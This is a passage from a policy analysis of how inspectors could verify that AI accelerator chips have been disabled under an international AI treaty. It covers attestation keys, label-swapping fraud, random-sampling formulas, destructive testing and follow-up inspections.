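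The states could also use guarantee processors from different manufacturers. In one version that Petrie and Aarne describe, three processors run the same instructions, compare their answers and settle disagreements by vote. This makes it harder for one manufacturer to falsify a result, although a single compromised processor might still disrupt the accelerator. Changes to the rules would need approval from an agreed group of states. All the states would also have to monitor the supply chain, because a factory could secretly build something else even if the design is sound.

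Another approach identifies a chip without the manufacturer's keys. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes using small differences in the timing of an accelerator's operations, combined with evidence of its network location. Inspectors could take these measurements after a conversion and repeat them on later visits. Comparing the results would help establish that the same chip was still there, but would not show its maximum capability.

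### Keys that may become obsolete

A chip's private key might also fail if someone finds a weakness in the mathematics behind it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

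An H100's identity key uses elliptic-curve cryptography, an older and widely used method. The statement doesn't show whether that key is affected, but it raises the question of whether anyone could replace the keys in old chips. If a weakness let an attacker calculate a private key from its public key, the attacker could sign false reports as the chip.

Replacing the keys may be difficult. The US National Security Agency warns that hardware roots of trust, the built-in components that other security checks depend on, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase (reported in gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The agency advises owners to plan to replace equipment where necessary.

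Nobody can rewrite a key burned into an H100's fuses. Nvidia might be able to issue firmware that creates a new key by a safer method, and inspectors could register that key while examining the chip. But the start-up code that checks the firmware can't be changed either. If its signature method became insecure, an owner could load firmware that reported any settings the owner chose.

A retirement record would be easier to preserve than repeated reports. Each state could store a copy when the chip signed it, and a later forgery could not change the copies the other side already held. Repeated reports would need a key that stayed secure for as long as the converted chip remained in use. If the key were compromised and the only solution were to replace the accelerator, its owner would lose the equipment that the conversion was supposed to save.

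## How would inspectors check a large batch of disabled chips?

Inspectors would need quick checks for every chip and slower ones for a random sample. Russian inspectors could, in principle, have closely examined each of the 41 converted B-52Hs, but 100,000 accelerators would be too many to examine that way. The rest of the procedure could follow the nuclear treaties, under which an owner declared its method, exhibited a first converted item and opened later ones to inspection.

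Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators that perform like an H100 and contain a retirement fuse of the kind described earlier. Blowing the fuse makes a chip useless for training but leaves it able to do some lighter work. To take the whole batch off the count, the two sides might follow these steps:

1. The owner declares how it will disable the chips.
2. It disables a few in front of the inspecting party, and both sides agree which features will identify a disabled chip.
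3. It lists every chip in the batch by a unique identifier.
4. Inspectors watch each chip work, then watch technicians disable it.
5. Inspectors examine a random sample more closely, and a laboratory takes a few of those chips apart.
6. Inspectors return later and take new samples.

### Agreeing on the method first

Under New START, the United States could keep converting bombers while Russia was still questioning the method. An AI treaty could instead count every chip until both sides accepted the method. The owner would declare which connections the fuse breaks, what readings to expect before and after the change, and what equipment might help someone reverse it.

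This would give each side a veto, which it could misuse to keep its rival's count high. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness, because the United States and China could each veto the decisions of the technical body that would approve methods of destroying chips. A deadline for technical objections would at least force a state to give its reasons.

Russia also complained that it could not be sure the other 40 bombers matched the one on display. An owner that chooses its own exhibit can prepare it specially, so the inspecting party should pick the chips. It would need several of each hardware version, because manufacturers sometimes revise a die during production. Inspectors would test these chips before and after the fuse blows, and the two sides would then record the features they agree on. These might include a resistance of millions of ohms at certain contacts and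 no response from the blocks that the fuse controls.

The inspecting party could also keep some of the disabled chips and try to restore them. A failed attempt would be only modestly reassuring, because Nvidia's fuses on the CMP 170HX lasted almost five years before anyone published a way around them. The parties should therefore agree in advance on what happens if someone defeats the fuse. For example, the disabled chips might return to the count until their owner fixed the weakness or destroyed the chips.

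### Listing every chip

Inspectors need a complete list of the chips to draw a random sample. Scher and colleagues' register would record serial numbers and the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in each large cluster. A list for conversion would also need each chip's hardware version, original memory and original number of working blocks.

The list's main weakness is that it covers only the chips the owner declares. Inspectors could check all 100,000 and learn nothing about another 5,000 in an undeclared building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

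*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, suggests starting the list at the factory. Governments would monitor the few plants that can make advanced chips, follow each chip through packaging and shipping, and enter its final owner in a shared directory. If chips disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. This would work well for new chips, but hundreds of thousands had already been sold when Shavit wrote, and many more have been sold since.

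Nuclear inspectors have relied too heavily on declarations in the past. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once concentrated on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The agency now considers a much wider range of information about each state.

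### Swapped chips and movable labels

Each entry on the list must also stay matched to the right chip. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert Nvidia-powered servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and secretly sent many of them on to China. The alleged conspirators set up thousands of non-working replicas in the company's storage sites and showed some of them to auditors. Before a government inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto the replicas and their boxes.

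One of the defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Another, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the identity of the company's representatives, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and test whether the equipment works.

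That last test would have exposed the replicas, because the auditors expected working servers. It would not help with disabled chips, because inspectors expect those not to work. An owner could present factory rejects, worn-out chips or empty imitations as newly disabled accelerators and keep the working accelerators. If the conversion left 40 blocks running, the owner could submit rejects with about 40 working blocks.

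Dead chips are easy to obtain. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 per cent were replaced each year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would collect about 450 failed ones a year. If it presented those as working chips it had disabled, it could secretly keep 450 good ones. In about 26 days, these could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft allows.

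Inspectors need to see each chip work before anyone disables it, as they would before shredding one, because a reject or an imitation couldn't pass a full-speed test. The chip would then sign its retirement record and stay on the bench, in full view, while a technician blew the fuse and an inspector measured the result. If this took five minutes a chip, 50 benches could process the whole batch in 21 eight-hour days.

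A single test of a whole cluster would be quicker but less reliable, because it could reveal that half the chips were dead but not that 1 per cent were. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests giving a data centre a puzzle that only a large number of chips in one place could solve in time. Suppose the puzzle takes 1,000 accelerators one minute. If ten of them were dead, the other 990 would need only 0.6 seconds longer, a delay that ordinary variation could easily hide.

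The owner might still swap chips between the test and the fuse, or carry working ones out of the building afterwards. Cameras would help, particularly if each one was in view of another, as Avellar and Grunewald propose for data centres. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles leaving certain former missile plants, but only if the vehicles were large enough to carry a relevant missile. An accelerator fits in a coat pocket, so guards at a conversion site would have to search people and bags as well as vehicles.

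### Identifiers that survive the conversion

A sticker is a poor identifier because anyone can move it to another chip. An engraved lid or circuit board is only slightly better, since a technician can put a different chip under the lid or on the board. Shavit relies on serial numbers burned into the chips, which inspectors could read electronically and visually. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists hard-to-fake identifiers as an unsolved problem, including the question of how much they would affect a chip's performance.

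Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then verifying the chip's identity cryptographically while it is switched on. A dead chip can't be verified this way, so inspectors would have to link its electronic identity to a physical feature before the fuse blew. They might photograph a small area of the package through a microscope and store the picture with the chip's last signed response. Fine scratches and irregularities in the surface would be much harder to copy than a printed number. The photograph should cover the computing die or material permanently bonded to it, so that nobody could transfer the photographed part to another chip.

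### How many chips to check

Some checks would take too long to carry out on every chip, such as removing the cooler and searching under a microscope for signs of repair. Inspectors would do these on a random sample. If the owner has falsely declared a fraction f of the batch, the chance that n random checks find at least one false chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the chips are false, each check has a 1 − f chance of picking a genuine one, and inspectors miss the fraud only if all n chips they check are genuine. With 1,000 false chips in 100,000, f is 0.01, and 299 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For smaller frauds, a 95 per cent chance requires roughly 3/f checks, so a fraud one-tenth the size would take about ten times as many.

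| False chips in 100,000 | Fraction | Checks for 95 per cent, by the formula | Checks if inspectors never pick a chip twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 | 298 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,486 |
| 17 | 0.017% | 17,621 | about 16,200 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 299,572 | 95,000 |

The formula assumes that inspectors might pick the same chip more than once. This makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the batch, but it overstates how many chips they need to check when the sample is a large part.

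The two middle rows are based on limits in Scher and colleagues' draft. Two hundred hidden H100s could complete a prohibited training run in about 58 days, and 17 H100s is one more than the draft would allow outside a monitored facility. Shavit estimates that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year if owners brought them to a central site. At that rate, looking for 200 false chips would take one or two inspectors working for a year, and looking for 17 would take about 16 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

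Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Inspectors should therefore decide how many false chips they can tolerate and adjust the sample to the size of the batch. Finding at least one of 200 false chips takes about 150 checks in a batch of 10,000 but about 15,000 in a batch of a million.

Sampling would have spared Russia almost no inspections, because inspectors would have to look at 39 of the 41 bombers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one false one. A single bomber also matters far more than a single chip. A restored B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, while one restored H100 would need more than 30 years to complete a prohibited training run, so an inspecting party can tolerate missing a few chips.

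The calculation works only if the owner can't influence the selection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends that inspectors choose chips by their unique identifiers and give little notice. The two sides could make the selection together by combining a secret random number from each, so that neither could steer the result.

Inspectors should also treat any selected chip in a disabled batch that the owner can't produce as a working one. A sample of 299 from a batch with 1 per cent false chips contains about three on average. If the owner could say that up to three of the selected chips had been lost or sent for repair, it would escape detection about 65 per cent of the time. Shavit proposes that governments investigate if an owner claims to have lost or destroyed a large number of chips.

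Inspectors may also fail to recognise a false chip when they see it. If they recognise one with probability d, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

When d is one-half, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. When d is zero, no number of checks is enough. If an owner has replaced good chips with convincing rejects, d is close to zero for every later inspection, so a larger sample can't make up for inspectors not having watched the chips work at the start.

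Shavit's formula makes a similar allowance. In that proposal, working chips occasionally save snapshots of the models they are training, and inspectors later look for evidence of a prohibited run. A chip that saves one snapshot every ten days, on average, has about a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in 30 days. Inspectors would find no evidence on the remaining chips, roughly 5 per cent, even if they picked chips that had been used in a prohibited run.

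### Taking a few chips apart

The laboratory would confirm that the fuse's outside contacts lead to the wires the computing blocks depend on. This test would destroy each chip examined. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on detecting malicious circuits hidden in chips, explains when destructive tests are practical. If all the chips in a batch have the same hidden circuit, testing a few is enough. If only 50 in a batch of 100,000 have it, the laboratory must destroy about 8 per cent of the batch for a 99 per cent chance of finding one. If only one chip in a batch of 10,000 has it, the laboratory must destroy 99 per cent of the batch for the same chance.

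Dissection is therefore useful for checking the fuse's design but unlikely to find a few rigged chips in a large batch. If the manufacturer had put false fuses, with contacts that led nowhere useful, in a tenth of the chips, dissecting 29 chips would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The owner would lose little by giving up 29 chips that it has already disabled.

The laboratory should dissect chips that have already passed the meter test. If the contacts and broken wires are where the manufacturer said, inspectors can trust the same meter reading more on other chips of that version. If a chip passed with its wires intact, the meter test is unreliable and the whole batch should go back into the count. Each hardware version would need its own dissections.

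Chipmakers will worry about what else the laboratory might see. The two sides could agree to image only the area around the fuse and the wires it cuts. To check more, they could compare the laboratory's scans with the secret design on a jointly verified computer that reported only whether the two matched. Shavit proposes a similar arrangement for confidential training records. Under that proposal, the developer gives inspectors a hash of each record in advance, so it can't later substitute a different one. A chipmaker could do the same with its design files.

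No one has yet found a reliable way to match a scanned chip layout to its design description. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open research problem and says that states still need to build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Until then, human experts would have to compare the images, and the manufacturer would have to accept that the experts might remember some of what they saw.

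### Coming back later

Inspectors who watch technicians disable a chip can confirm only what happened that day. They make later visits to find chips that the owner has since restored, replaced or removed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* uses the term "tampering inspections" for checks on whether people have altered working chips, and the term would also fit these visits.

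The faster an owner could restore chips, the more often inspectors would have to visit. An owner restoring 50 chips a day could complete a prohibited training run in about three weeks. After two weeks, it would have restored 700 chips, or 0.7 per cent of the batch, and completed less than half the run. Inspectors who checked 427 chips every two weeks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a restored or missing chip by then, leaving other states about a week to respond. They would make about 11,000 checks a year, which would need 11 inspectors at Shavit's rate.

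Inspectors could have the chips sent to them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the American government could pick exported chips at random and require their owners to send them to a nearby embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. They believe this would not burden data centres much, since staff already replace failed chips and the government could lend a spare. Sending in disabled chips from storage would be easier still. Embassy and trade office staff would need training to recognise imitations and swapped serial numbers.

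Shavit also suggests a neutral inspection site for owners who don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. Staff could remove storage drives and other sensitive parts before sending the equipment. But inspectors would then see only the disabled chips the owner sent, and not the building they came from, where someone might be restoring the others.

People who work for the owner might also provide evidence. Swapping or restoring 1,000 chips would take technicians, drivers and guards, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six layers of verification, partly because states could set them up without new technology. They caution that the results would depend on how many people were involved and how loyal they were.

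### What published proposals say about disabled chips

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly deal with working chips. Baker and colleagues' six layers are meant to show what large numbers of chips are doing and whether anyone is hiding more chips. The layers include personnel measures, security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

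Scher and Thiergart would exempt computing facilities from checks on large training runs if their equipment could not support such a run. They suggest deciding which facilities qualify by the type of chip or the number of AI chips at a site, though even fairly small data centres may need monitoring because a training run could be split across several sites. Exempting converted chips would be a natural extension, but inspectors would have to judge each altered chip instead of reading its model name.

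Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* has no category for converted chips and doesn't describe how a chip might be released from control once it can no longer do what the agreement restricts. Under its scheme, new chips go into monitored facilities, and hidden chips are moved there or dismantled when found. If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, the operator switches it off and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. As a last resort, the operator shuts down the whole facility.

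The draft by Scher and colleagues comes slightly closer because its destruction rules also cover chips made "permanently inoperable", which could include one with a hole through its die. But the articles on counting, producing and using chips (Articles V to VII) contain no provision for releasing a chip that has lost its counted capability and can still do other work.

The draft's definitions would also make it hard to avoid its limits by partly disabling chips. They cover hardware that people could repurpose for AI, even if nobody designed it for that. They also set limits on both a cluster's computing rate and its memory, and a cluster is covered if it exceeds either one. If only computing rate counted, an owner could keep 52 H100s with 40 working blocks each outside a monitored facility. But each chip would still have its 80 gigabytes of memory, so the seventeenth would put the cluster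 over the memory limit.

Adding chips up this way makes sense because an owner that cut 100,000 H100s to 40 blocks each would still have as much computing power as about 30,000 complete ones. The owner could use the cut-down chips together to finish a prohibited training run in around nine hours, without restoring any of the disabled blocks.

A closely related draft treaty appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the treaty's notes, monitoring chips is preferable to getting rid of them, a view Scher and colleagues share, but today's chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until security improves, either inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off. The notes do not cover conversion, which might give some owners a third option.
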